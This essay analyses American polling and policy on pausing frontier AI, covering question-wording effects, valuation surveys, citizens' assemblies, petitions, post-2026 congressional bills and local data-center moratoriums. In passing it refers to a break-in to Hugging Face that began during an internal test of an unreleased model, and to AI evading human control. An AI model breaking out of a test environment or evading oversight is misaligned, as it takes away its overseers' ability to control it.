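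Mentioning China seems to raise support for fast AI development less than one might expect. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it right the first time, and 23% wanted speed even if it meant mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which about 20% chose the faster option, "rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China". But the polls were seven months apart and differed in other ways. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to give each version of the question to a random half of one sample.

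In Gallup's survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 59% wanted both this lead and safety rules (80 + 79 − 100). They may have thought the country could have both, but it is harder to believe that it could pause AI development and keep its lead. As with the nuclear freeze, support might depend on what the rival does, so pollsters could ask supporters of an AI pause whether they would still want one if Chinese companies kept developing AI.

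Offering a "don't know" option also affects poll results. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right and 16% weren't sure. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC in which 64% said "too fast" and 27% said "about right". The three possible speeds added up to 99% in that poll, leaving almost nobody unsure. Without an easy way to say "not sure", people apparently moved to the middle answer, while the share who said "too fast" hardly changed.

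### Polls on a pause or a ban

In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked adults about a proposal from "some experts" to halt work for a time on AI that could do most tasks better than people, until the country had stricter rules. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% of respondents supported the pause, including 36% who strongly favored it. The question did not mention any drawbacks or any experts who disagreed.

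Two polls from September 2026 followed the summer's accidents. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill within a week of its announcement. Common Dreams reports that 68% supported it, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. Quinnipiac asked how fast companies should develop powerful AI and offered four options. The Egyptian news site El Balad reports in *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* that 30% wanted a pause until experts could assess the systems' safety, 47% wanted to slow down for the same purpose, 14% wanted the current pace and 5% wanted to go faster.

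| Poll | Who answered | Restriction | For | Against, or chose something else | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | 1,509 adults | Temporary pause until stronger regulations | 67% | 16% | 17% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Pause, or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | The same voters | Pause, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |
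| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | About 7% |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | U.S. public | Pause, or one of three other speeds | 30% | 66% | About 4% |

Support for a pause is about two-thirds when the alternative is doing nothing, and less than a third when people can choose something milder. Many who say yes to a pause would therefore accept something milder. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly concluded in September that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. However, a ballot question usually offers only yes or no. If the 47% in Quinnipiac's poll had to choose between a pause and the current pace, many would presumably choose the pause.

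The milder options also have an unfair advantage. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for safety rules, told respondents that mandatory standards would prevent AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. It didn't mention that the standards might fail or that companies might get around them. Similarly, the institute found that support for a local ban on data centers fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a data center with AI guardrails and worker retraining. These results show that people prefer regulation that works to a ban, but they might choose differently if they doubted it would work.

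The Data for Progress figure has a different problem: it covers both a pause and a permanent ban, so respondents who wanted only one had to accept or reject both. The bill also includes prison terms and company charters, which are absent from the proposal as Common Dreams describes it. Opponents would bring these up in a campaign, and early leads often shrink when they do.

### The survey on superintelligence

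The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, commissioned a much longer survey in the fall of 2025. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read that "superhuman AI" would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", that proponents expected enormous benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks. They then rated reasons for and against building it, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

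Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it was proven safe and controllable. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits that figure into 30% who wanted it never to be developed and 34% who would accept it after confirmation that it could be made safe and controlled. So less than a third supported a permanent ban, which Sanders and Casar later proposed.

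The institute's president, Max Tegmark, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently subtracted from 100% the 5% who wanted companies to build it as quickly as possible. But the pollsters counted 16% as "bought in" to continued development, including people who would let companies build superhuman AI through normal business processes. Another 16% had ambiguous views. Tegmark's figure therefore makes the respondents sound much more united against superintelligence than they were.

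Respondents could also support any number of approaches to regulation. An immediate pause until developers proved advanced AI safe got 64% support, and regulating AI "like software" got at least as much. At least 28% must therefore have supported both (64 + 64 − 100), although software companies can normally release new products without permission. The minimum overlap was larger in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control and 66% preferred standards to a pause, so at least 48% did both.

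These people weren't necessarily confused, since someone can want proof of control before anyone builds a superhuman system and still be happy for companies to improve today's systems under strict rules. But people also tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements when asked about them one at a time, and a legislator can't enact all of them at once. That is a good reason to trust forced-choice questions more than questions that only measure approval.

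### Voting on a policy at a stated price

The trade-offs above leave unclear what the respondent would give up. "Slower progress" could mean a worse chatbot next year or a cancer drug that arrives too late. Economists deal with this by describing a policy, stating what it would cost the respondent's household, and asking how the respondent would vote on it in a referendum. A computer assigns the cost at random, so the people who see a high cost are otherwise similar to those who see a low one.

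For an AI pause, the question might be:

> Suppose there were a national vote on whether to stop companies from training more powerful AI models for two years. If the measure passed, your household would pay $120 more in taxes each year. Would you vote for or against it?

Other respondents would see $20, $60 or $400. The researchers then fit a curve to the share who vote yes at each price. A common one is:

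P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(a − b × cost)))

Here P(yes) is the probability of a yes vote, *a* sets the level of support when the policy is free, and *b* sets how fast support falls as the cost rises. Suppose the estimates are a = 1.2 and b = 0.01 per dollar. Then 77% would vote for a free pause, 65% for one that costs $60 and 23% for one that costs $240. Support is exactly 50% when a − b × cost equals zero, so the median willingness to pay is a/b = 1.2/0.01, or $120, and the pause would lose at any higher price.

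A campaigner can use the median to judge whether a measure would pass, but an economist comparing its total benefits with its costs needs the average, which is higher because a few people would pay a lot. With the same curve, and assuming that nobody's willingness to pay is negative, the average is ln(1 + exp(a))/b, or about $146. The benefits of a pause costing every household $130 would therefore exceed its costs, but the measure would still lose the vote.

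This method became well known after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989. Richard Carson and colleagues asked 1,043 Americans whether they would vote for a program to prevent another such spill at a one-time cost of $10 to $120. The median household would pay about $31, which came to $2.8 billion for the country. The estimate was so controversial that the government asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to review the method. In 1993 the panel cautiously approved it and recommended the referendum format, because people are more used to voting on a price than to naming one.

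The usual objection to such surveys is that respondents don't actually have to pay. James Murphy and colleagues compared real and hypothetical payments across 28 studies in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). The hypothetical amounts were typically about 35% higher, and in some studies many times higher. This bias can badly distort the median. In the example above, if honest answers would have given a = 0.6, the true median is $60. The survey would have doubled the median, even though it overstated support by only about 12 to 15 points at prices up to $120.

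The bias isn't inevitable. In *Is Hypothetical Bias Universal?* (2006), Robert Johnston surveyed residents of a Rhode Island village about paying for a public water supply before they voted on it in a binding referendum. He found no significant difference between their answers and the votes. The residents knew that the question was real and understood what they would get. Neither is true of most Americans asked about a pause on frontier AI, so a survey on that will probably exaggerate support more.

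People also struggle to adjust what they would pay to the size of the benefit. William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds, and the average answers were $80, $78 and $88. A survey on AI would need to check whether people offer more for a pause that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1% than for one that cuts it from 5% to 4%. If they didn't, the dollar figure would mostly measure how much they dislike the idea of a catastrophe.

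In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones estimated the value of reducing AI risk from what people already give up to avoid other risks of death, rather than by asking them about AI. If society values preventing one death at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones argues that spending at least 1% of national income a year could be justified even if one ignores future generations. That is over $2,000 a year for each American household, far more than the invented $120.

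Jones's method and a survey could easily give results that far apart, because he assumes that the danger is real and the money reduces it, and voters may doubt both. Researchers could separate these doubts by also asking respondents how likely they think a catastrophe is and how much they think a pause would help.

In 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis used a similar question to measure the value users get from AI. They asked Americans who use generative AI (tools such as chatbots and image generators) how much they would need to be paid to give it up for a month, and the average was about $98. A pause that left existing models available would preserve this value but delay improvements, which are much harder to price because nobody has used them yet.

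### Giving people time and information

Most people who answer a poll on superintelligence have spent less than a minute thinking about the policy. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation tries to address this by having survey respondents read a briefing and rate arguments from both sides before they choose. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the briefing from a February 2024 survey, which starts with harms from AI programs already in use. A newer survey of 1,202 adults ran from 30 July to 7 August 2025, soon after the White House recommended against regulation. The University of Maryland reports that respondents were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but majorities of Republicans and Democrats still favored all five domestic proposals before Congress. The program's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*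 calls the support "overwhelming".

So hearing a good counterargument doesn't necessarily change people's minds about AI rules. But the respondents had nobody to discuss it with, and the proposals were milder than a pause.

In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, give its members balanced reading material, let them talk in small groups and question experts, and then ask the same questions again. James Fishkin of Stanford, who developed the method, helped run one in 2019 with 523 American voters and a comparison group who didn't deliberate. Democrats' support for giving every newborn a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans' support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply for legal status fell from 79% to 40%. Policies that sound attractive to one's own side can lose a lot of support when people examine them, and an AI pause might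 too.

Stanford ran a deliberative poll on generative AI in October 2023 with 1,545 people from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Participants read about chatbots, met by video and questioned experts. Their opinion of AI's effects became somewhat more positive overall, and most accepted chatbots that behave like humans as long as users know they are talking to a chatbot. Meta paid for the event and wanted advice on its products, so participants didn't discuss whether to stop building more powerful models. People at the Harvard event on extinction risk became more worried, probably because they heard about a different subject and had chosen to attend.

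In 2019, two British citizens' juries compared AI systems that were accurate but couldn't explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population, and met for five days to hear expert witnesses. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), Sabine van der Veer and colleagues report that the jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much. A poll that asked whether AI should explain its decisions would almost certainly have found a large majority in favor and missed this distinction.

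In Taiwan, public deliberation led to a law requiring online platforms to verify who pays for an advertisement. Scammers had been using AI to imitate celebrities in online advertisements. In March 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 volunteers who together matched the population. They discussed the problem online in groups of about ten. More than 85% supported a package of measures that included the verification requirement, and parliament passed the law in July. The choice was easy because few benefit from fake advertisements besides criminals and, indirectly, the platforms.

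### Ireland's assemblies and referendums

Members of an assembly are no longer typical voters once they have studied the subject. A country can seek both informed advice and the public's consent by holding an assembly and then a referendum, as Ireland did on abortion.

Ireland's constitution had effectively banned abortion since 1983. In 2016 parliament set up a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chaired by a judge. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, region and social class. Over five weekends they heard from doctors, lawyers, campaigners and women who had faced the decision. In April 2017, 87% voted against keeping the ban as it was, and 64% recommended allowing abortion for any reason. Most politicians hadn't expected the members to go so far. A parliamentary committee studied the recommendations and proposed a limit of twelve weeks, and the government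 published an outline of the law it would pass if the ban were repealed. In a referendum on 25 May 2018, 66.4% voted for repeal.

The assembly gave cautious politicians evidence that a moderate-looking group of citizens would accept a liberal law, and it turned a general wish for change into a proposal that people could read before voting. These effects probably mattered more than persuasion, since most voters told the broadcaster RTÉ's exit poll that they hadn't changed their minds in the previous five years. Campaigners for an AI pause need both similar evidence and a specific proposal.

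The combination can also fail. Another Irish assembly recommended replacing the constitution's language about women's duties in the home and widening its definition of the family. The government rewrote the proposals, weakening the promise of support for carers. In March 2024, 67.7% of voters rejected the family amendment and 73.9% rejected the care amendment. Because the government had changed the text, it isn't clear whether voters disagreed with the assembly or the government. If an assembly recommended a pause with a fixed end date and a legislature removed the date, a defeat would be just as hard to interpret.

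Oregon has a smaller version that fits American ballot measures. A panel of about 20 randomly chosen voters spends several days on a measure and writes a page of findings, which the state prints in the pamphlet it sends to every voter. In 2014 a panel studied a measure on labeling genetically modified food and split, with 9 in favor and 11 against. The measure lost by only 837 votes out of about 1.5 million. The panel's split was close to the result partly by luck, since 20 random people can easily be 20 points off. Even 99 people can be off by ten points, so an assembly's reasons are more useful than its percentages.

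### What a petition measures

A petition doesn't record how many people disagree. The number of signatures depends on how many people support the demand, how many of them the organizers reach, and how many of those sign. In a state with 10 million adults, a demand with 60% support would get 6,000 signatures if its organizers reached 1% of its supporters and a tenth of those signed. A less popular demand, with 10% support, would get 100,000 if its organizers reached a fifth of its supporters and half of those signed.

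The largest petition on the British Parliament's website had the same weakness. In March 2019, more than six million people asked the government to cancel Britain's departure from the European Union. In the general election that December, the Liberal Democrats promised to do that and received 3.7 million votes, while the Conservatives won a majority of seats by promising to leave. Some signers had good tactical reasons to vote Labour, but six million intense supporters plainly weren't a majority of the country.

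The European Citizens' Initiative lets people ask the European Commission to propose an EU law. Organizers have a year to collect a million signatures, with a minimum number in each of at least seven countries. A million is about 0.2% of the EU's population, so the threshold tests whether a group can organize across borders. If the organizers reach it, the Commission has to meet them and explain what it will do, but it can refuse to propose a law.

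*Reclaim Your Face*, an initiative to ban mass surveillance with facial recognition and similar technology, collected only about 80,000 signatures before its deadline in 2022. Two years later, the EU's AI Act prohibited some of the same practices, with exceptions for the police. The initiative's failure was therefore a poor guide to what lawmakers would accept. The groups behind it had also lobbied parliament directly, which probably mattered more than the signatures.

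Some petitions carry weight because of who signs them. When the Future of Life Institute published its statement against superintelligence in October 2025, it had more than 1,000 signatories, including Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Duchess of Sussex, according to Fortune (2025). The list showed that the idea had supporters on the left and the right, and among people who know a lot about AI or national security. But a thousand signatures, in a country of some 260 million adults, couldn't show what the public thought, which is presumably why the Institute released its poll at the same time.

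### How the methods compare

| Method | Who answers | What they know | Whether they face the cost | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of everyone, though online panels rely on volunteers | A sentence or two | Rarely, and only in general terms | Nothing directly |
| Referendum-style valuation | The same | A description and a price | A definite sum, but nobody collects it | Nothing directly |
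| Deliberative poll | A few hundred people from a random sample who agree to take part | Balanced material and discussion | They discuss it but don't pay | Advice, which sponsors may ignore |
| Citizens' assembly | Usually 20 to 150 people who match the population | Days or weeks of evidence | The same | Recommendations, sometimes a referendum |
| Petition | Supporters whom the organizers reach | Whatever the organizers tell them | Only the effort of signing | A reply, a debate or a place on the ballot |
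| Binding referendum | Everyone who chooses to vote | Whatever the campaigns and the media tell them | Yes, if the measure passes | A law |

The column on cost shows why these methods often find more support for restriction than would remain after a campaign. Even a deliberative poll doesn't expose participants to the months of paid advertising that voters see from companies that stand to lose a lot of money.

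The more time a method gives people to learn about a policy, the harder it is to recruit a representative group. A pollster can reach 2,000 people because answering takes ten minutes, but an assembly that meets over five weekends will lose parents of small children and people with two jobs unless it pays them and provides childcare. Even then, people who like politics are more likely to accept the invitation.

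A state considering a ballot question on a pause could combine several methods by testing the exact text on one large random sample. Some respondents would see only the question, while others would also see a randomly assigned cost, the strongest argument from each side, or a statement that China would not pause. A few hundred would deliberate for a weekend before answering. If support held up in every group, legislators would have much better evidence than a single poll provides. If it fell sharply only among people shown a cost of several hundred dollars, the sponsors would know they had to make the pause cheaper or show that their opponents' estimate was wrong.

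## What a vote changes in law

A party that wins an election still has to decide what voters wanted, agree on a text and overcome opposition before it can change the law. A month after Democrats won Congress, they had many AI bills but hadn't agreed on which ideas should become law, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). A ballot measure's text is already written when people vote on it, but officials still have to enforce it, and judges or state legislators can overturn it.

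### How legislators interpret an election

Politicians claim a mandate when they say that voters elected them to carry out a particular policy. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl argued that an election result can't support such a claim, because it shows whom people chose and not why. But legislators who believe there is a mandate can still change how they vote. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson studied the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, after which politicians and journalists widely agreed that voters had sent a message. They found that members of Congress shifted their votes toward the supposed message, then mostly returned to their usual voting patterns within months.

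If the same happens after 2026, a strict AI law will have its best chance of passing in early 2027. Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer predicted that a bill on frontier models would pass then and that Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026).

But the message of 2026 is less clear. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters seem to have given lawmakers "a mandate to address AI policy". They cite the exit poll in which more than half of voters called AI and data centers an important factor. Many more voters said the same of corruption and the cost of living. A legislator could also "address" AI with anything from an audit to a ban.

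Legislators often misjudge what their constituents want. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed 3,765 state legislators and candidates. Politicians in both parties, especially Republicans, greatly overestimated how conservative voters were on issues such as gun control. One likely reason is that conservatives contacted them more often. A member of Congress who hears about AI mainly from angry neighbors of a data center, or mainly from industry lobbyists, could make a similar mistake in either direction.

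Good polling can correct such mistakes if legislators look at it. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled New Mexicans about a state spending proposal and sent a random half of the state's representatives the results for their own districts. Those representatives were more likely to vote as their constituents wished (*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, 2011). But when Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter offered 2,346 legislators a website showing their constituents' opinions, only 11% opened it, and those who did became no better at judging those opinions.

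### The demands after the election

On 4 November Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that a pause on advanced AI, regulation of the industry and a ban on superintelligence should top the party's agenda "on day 1". MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports that Greg Casar reposted her message with the word "Yes!".

In *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, an article hostile to the proposal, Heffernan counts 12 co-sponsors of the House bill to ban superintelligence, all Democrats. With Casar, they make up 3% of the House. The bill had not had a hearing or a vote in either chamber.

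Bernie Sanders used the local votes to argue for a national halt to data center construction. UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* quotes his reasons, including jobs, the environment and the future of humanity. The Cato Institute objects that he turned decisions about local land into a case for federal intervention.

The local votes are a small basis for a national policy. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes on local moratoriums, 77% of them for restrictions. According to Think Big Picture's *Elections Have Consequences*, the Democrats led the national House vote by 14.2 points, or about 17 million votes, which implies that about 120 million people voted (17 million ÷ 0.142). About one in 450 of them voted on a local moratorium.

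Sanders could cite national polls to show that opposition is much broader, but people who oppose a data center nearby may not want to stop one in another state. His bill would stop data center construction even in places like Clarksville, Arkansas, where voters approved a data center's financing. The halt would last until Congress passed laws that, among other things, gave each community a veto over data centers. Those laws would be closer than the halt to what most local campaigners wanted.

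The number of members who promised such a policy is better evidence of support in Congress. Slade and colleagues, who write for the progressive news organization More Perfect Union, found at least 47 winning congressional candidates who had campaigned for a federal moratorium. But even if all 47 were in the House, they would make up less than a fifth of its 260 Democrats.

Casar's priorities changed between September and December. In September he and Sanders said their superintelligence bill should be a top priority, and on election night he said the same of protecting Americans from "AI billionaires", Miller and colleagues report. In December the two measures he expected to pass early were a minimum wage of $20 to $25 an hour and a ban on stock trading by politicians, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *As Democrats take Congress, Greg Casar pitches his caucus’ progressive agenda* (2026).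 His program also targeted companies that use AI and personal data to raise prices. He may want the superintelligence bill as much as before but think a higher minimum wage is easier to pass. But few voters named AI as their top issue, so Democrats risk little by dealing with it later.

### The White House

Trump held his position after the defeat. On 6 November he wrote that "only foolish leadership" would refuse data centers, according to Raw Story's *Trump sneers at mass revolt over pet crusade* (2026). He also said he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence" and offered to work with states that wanted it. His administration uses that term for AI in general, so he may not have been endorsing the systems that Sanders wants to ban.

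Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, was confident that construction would continue because local initiatives would mostly not affect existing projects. He is probably right about those projects. But Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said building would become harder, and shares in several data center companies fell sharply the day after the election.

### Sixty senators or a two-thirds majority

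Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. With 56 seats, Democrats need four Republicans, and more if any of their own senators defect. Trump can then veto the bill. If everyone votes, overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 30 in the House.

A procedure called reconciliation lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Democrats plan to use it in the spring for health care. They could also use it to tax data centers, but almost certainly not to pause AI, because its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Trump could veto a reconciliation bill too.

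Democrats also disagree among themselves. Popli estimates in *A Guide to the 4 Caucuses That Could Shape the Democratic House* that the centrist New Democrat Coalition will have 142 members, more than half of the party's representatives. They include Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, so supporting AI regulation is compatible with belonging to the party's center. But many of the coalition's new members come from competitive districts and have good reason to prefer bills that Republicans can support too.

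The industry network Leading the Future supported 41 of the incoming members of Congress, according to NDTV Profit, but they won't necessarily all vote as it wishes. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support, wants federal legislation to preserve "American innovation and competitiveness", which is close to the network's position. He may well have held that view before the network spent any money.

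Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, publicly supported state AI rules even though the network had backed him. As governor he can sign or veto bills that set such rules, so his disagreement with the network could matter more than one congressman's. But Congress could override any law he signed.

### The bills with a better chance

The election has already affected one bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, by Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte. The bill would require safety disclosures from developers of frontier AI. The original version would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Two weeks after the election, Trahan released an outline that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*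 (2026). Lau and colleagues report that her version would also require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

By 1 December Obernolte had not accepted the changes. Trahan no longer needs Republican votes to pass a bill in the House, but Democrats need four Republican senators to pass it in the Senate. Strengthening her bill makes it more likely to fail there, because Republicans who might accept federal safety rules in exchange for a single national standard would no longer get that standard.

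The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, also has sponsors from both parties. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. The bill would cover a system if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million and a company offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

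Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not apply if the same accident happened again. It covers systems that companies already offer to customers and incidents outside structured testing, whereas the break-in began during an internal test with an unreleased model. Voters who heard that Congress had passed a "kill switch" would probably assume it covered a case like this.

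House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post in November. He wanted the bill passed before the old Congress ended on 3 January. More than two dozen members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation. But some incoming committee leaders opposed a special House committee on AI because it would take power from their own. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee.

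A party can also fail to get a law by demanding too much. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Senate Democrats blocked a bill that would have made states consider rules for sharing data centers' electricity costs. Schumer called it "toothless". Democrats preferred a bill requiring centers that need at least 150 megawatts to pay for their effects on the grid. That bill would help customers more if it passed, but it would also need 60 votes.

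Congress can investigate companies without 60 Senate votes or Trump's signature. From January, Democratic committee chairs can demand documents and call executives to testify. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of promises to investigate technology companies. In one letter, Casar and 36 other House Democrats asked regulators to examine Google's plan to cut schools off from its search engine if they disable AI for students. Investigations can expose problems and build support for a law, but committees can't use them to order a company to stop training a model.

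Outside groups kept pressing for more, and in early December an organization called Irreplaceable started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modeled on the nuclear freeze. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, said a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation. That is a reasonable argument for a temporary halt, but Congress would have to pass the pause first, which is probably harder than passing the safety rules themselves.

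### What states and cities can do sooner

Governors and councils can act without Congress. Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, said she would halt new data centers until the state had new safeguards. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that the council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5–0 six days after the election to extend its moratorium until 30 June 2027. Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45% of planned data center capacity in the United States, International Business Times reports. With moratoriums on that scale, states could slow AI development more than any bill likely to pass Congress in 2027, although companies could still move some projects.

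Some winning candidates made promises that their new office gives them no power to keep. According to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), James Talarico, elected to the U.S. Senate from Texas, had called for ending the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which is projected to cost the state $3.3 billion. Only the state legislature can repeal the exemption.

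State bills can fail even when one party controls both the legislature and the governor's office. In April Maine's Democratic legislature voted to stop permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed the bill, as Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* reports. At least 21 Maine towns and cities had adopted similar limits.

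### What can happen to a measure that voters passed

People often propose an initiative because legislators have refused to act. If it passes, the same legislators and their officials usually have to carry it out. In *Stealing the Initiative* (2001), a study of winning initiatives in California, Elisabeth Gerber, Arthur Lupia, Mathew McCubbins and Roderick Kiewiet argue that officials who dislike a measure comply with it when complying is easy and somebody can notice and punish them if they don't. Otherwise they may carry out only part of it, or none.

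In 1986, 73% of California voters approved a measure making English the state's official language. It required the legislature to enforce this with appropriate laws, but legislators never passed any, and state agencies kept publishing documents in other languages. The measure set an aim without specifying what anyone had to do. A measure requiring California to make AI "safe" could easily end the same way.

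Some state constitutions also let legislators repeal an initiative. In November 2016 South Dakota's voters narrowly approved a law that limited lobbyists' gifts and created an ethics commission. Legislators, some of whom had sued to stop it, repealed it three months later. They declared an emergency, which prevented opponents from forcing a referendum on the repeal.

Local measures face another risk, because states can usually override their cities. In 2014 about 59% of voters in Denton, Texas, approved a ban on fracking, which extracts oil and gas by breaking rock underground. An industry association and a state agency sued the next day. Six months later Governor Greg Abbott signed a law that took most control over drilling away from cities, and Denton repealed its ban.

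The closest precedent for pausing a technology until it is proven safe comes from Maui County, Hawaii. In 2014 its voters narrowly approved a moratorium on growing genetically modified crops until studies had shown them to be safe. Opponents, mainly Monsanto and Dow, spent about $8 million and lost, then went to court. A federal judge struck down the measure in 2015 because federal and state law already covered the subject, and an appeals court agreed. Neither court decided whether the crops were safe. Courts could strike down a state's voter-approved AI pause in the same way if Congress had passed a preemption law.

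About half of the data center limits that voters approved in November 2026 are in Ohio, where the constitution gives cities considerable power over their own affairs but lets general state laws override some local rules. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4 to 3 that the city of Munroe Falls couldn't enforce its own permit rules against a company with a state drilling license. If Ohio's legislature gave a state board sole power to approve data centers, companies could use that ruling to challenge the local limits. Governor-elect Amy Acton might veto such a law, since she campaigned for a moratorium, and legislators might not want to overrule so many towns where limits won by large margins.

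In the short term, a dispute over which projects a limit covers is more likely. A company that already has its permits and has started building can often finish under the old rules, even after voters change them. In Trenton, Ohio, the developer Prologis says the new 25-megawatt limit doesn't cover its site. If the city disagreed, a judge might have to decide whether Prologis had done enough work before the vote to build a large data center despite the limit.

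The local bans should be fairly easy to enforce. City officials only have to refuse a permit, anyone can see whether a large data center is going up, and the recalls in Piqua showed that voters can punish officials who ignore them. Many of the Ohio bans are also part of city charters, which councils can't amend without another vote.

Compliance with an AI pause would be much harder to check. A training run looks like any other work inside a data center, so officials would depend on company records, inspectors and employees willing to report violations. *Stealing the Initiative* implies that officials who disliked the pause could then neglect it at little risk. To prevent this, the drafters would need to require inspections, set penalties and let citizens or another agency sue if officials didn't enforce the pause.

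### Whether voters should settle technical risks

Critics of referendums could object that most voters have no way to judge whether a model trained with 10^25 operations is dangerous. The law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013) that voters also have little reason to inform themselves, because one vote almost never decides the result. The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that people have a right not to have incompetent decision-makers, whether jurors or voters, impose serious risks on them. A badly designed pause in AI development could delay a medical cure, and ending a pause at the wrong time could do even more harm.

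Evidence suggests that the public and experts rank dangers differently. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic compared rankings of 30 activities and technologies. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. Experts mostly ranked activities by expected deaths per year, but other people also considered whether an accident could be catastrophic and whether those exposed had chosen to take the risk. Slovic didn't conclude that laypeople were simply ignorant, and these considerations can matter even to people who know the death rates.

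In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano suggests that citizens should choose the aims of policy, and experts and officials should work out the means. For AI, voters could decide how much risk to accept for which benefits, and a regulator would decide which tests to run. William Lawrence claimed in Michigan that even a 1% chance of human extinction is too much. People can agree or disagree with that judgment about acceptable risk without knowing anything about computing.

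In 1986 the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that accidents at a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. If that other risk is 5 in 10,000 a year, the plant may add 5 in 10 million. The 0.1% limit is a value judgment, which voters could have made instead of the commissioners. Engineers can then estimate whether a plant meets the limit from the failure rates of its pumps and valves.

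For superintelligence, the division works less well, because no comparable method exists for estimating the risk. AP reports that Dario Amodei put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four, while others consider catastrophe very unlikely. If voters set a limit of 1%, the result would depend almost entirely on whose estimate the regulator believed. Many of the people best qualified to estimate the risk work for the companies the limit would restrict.

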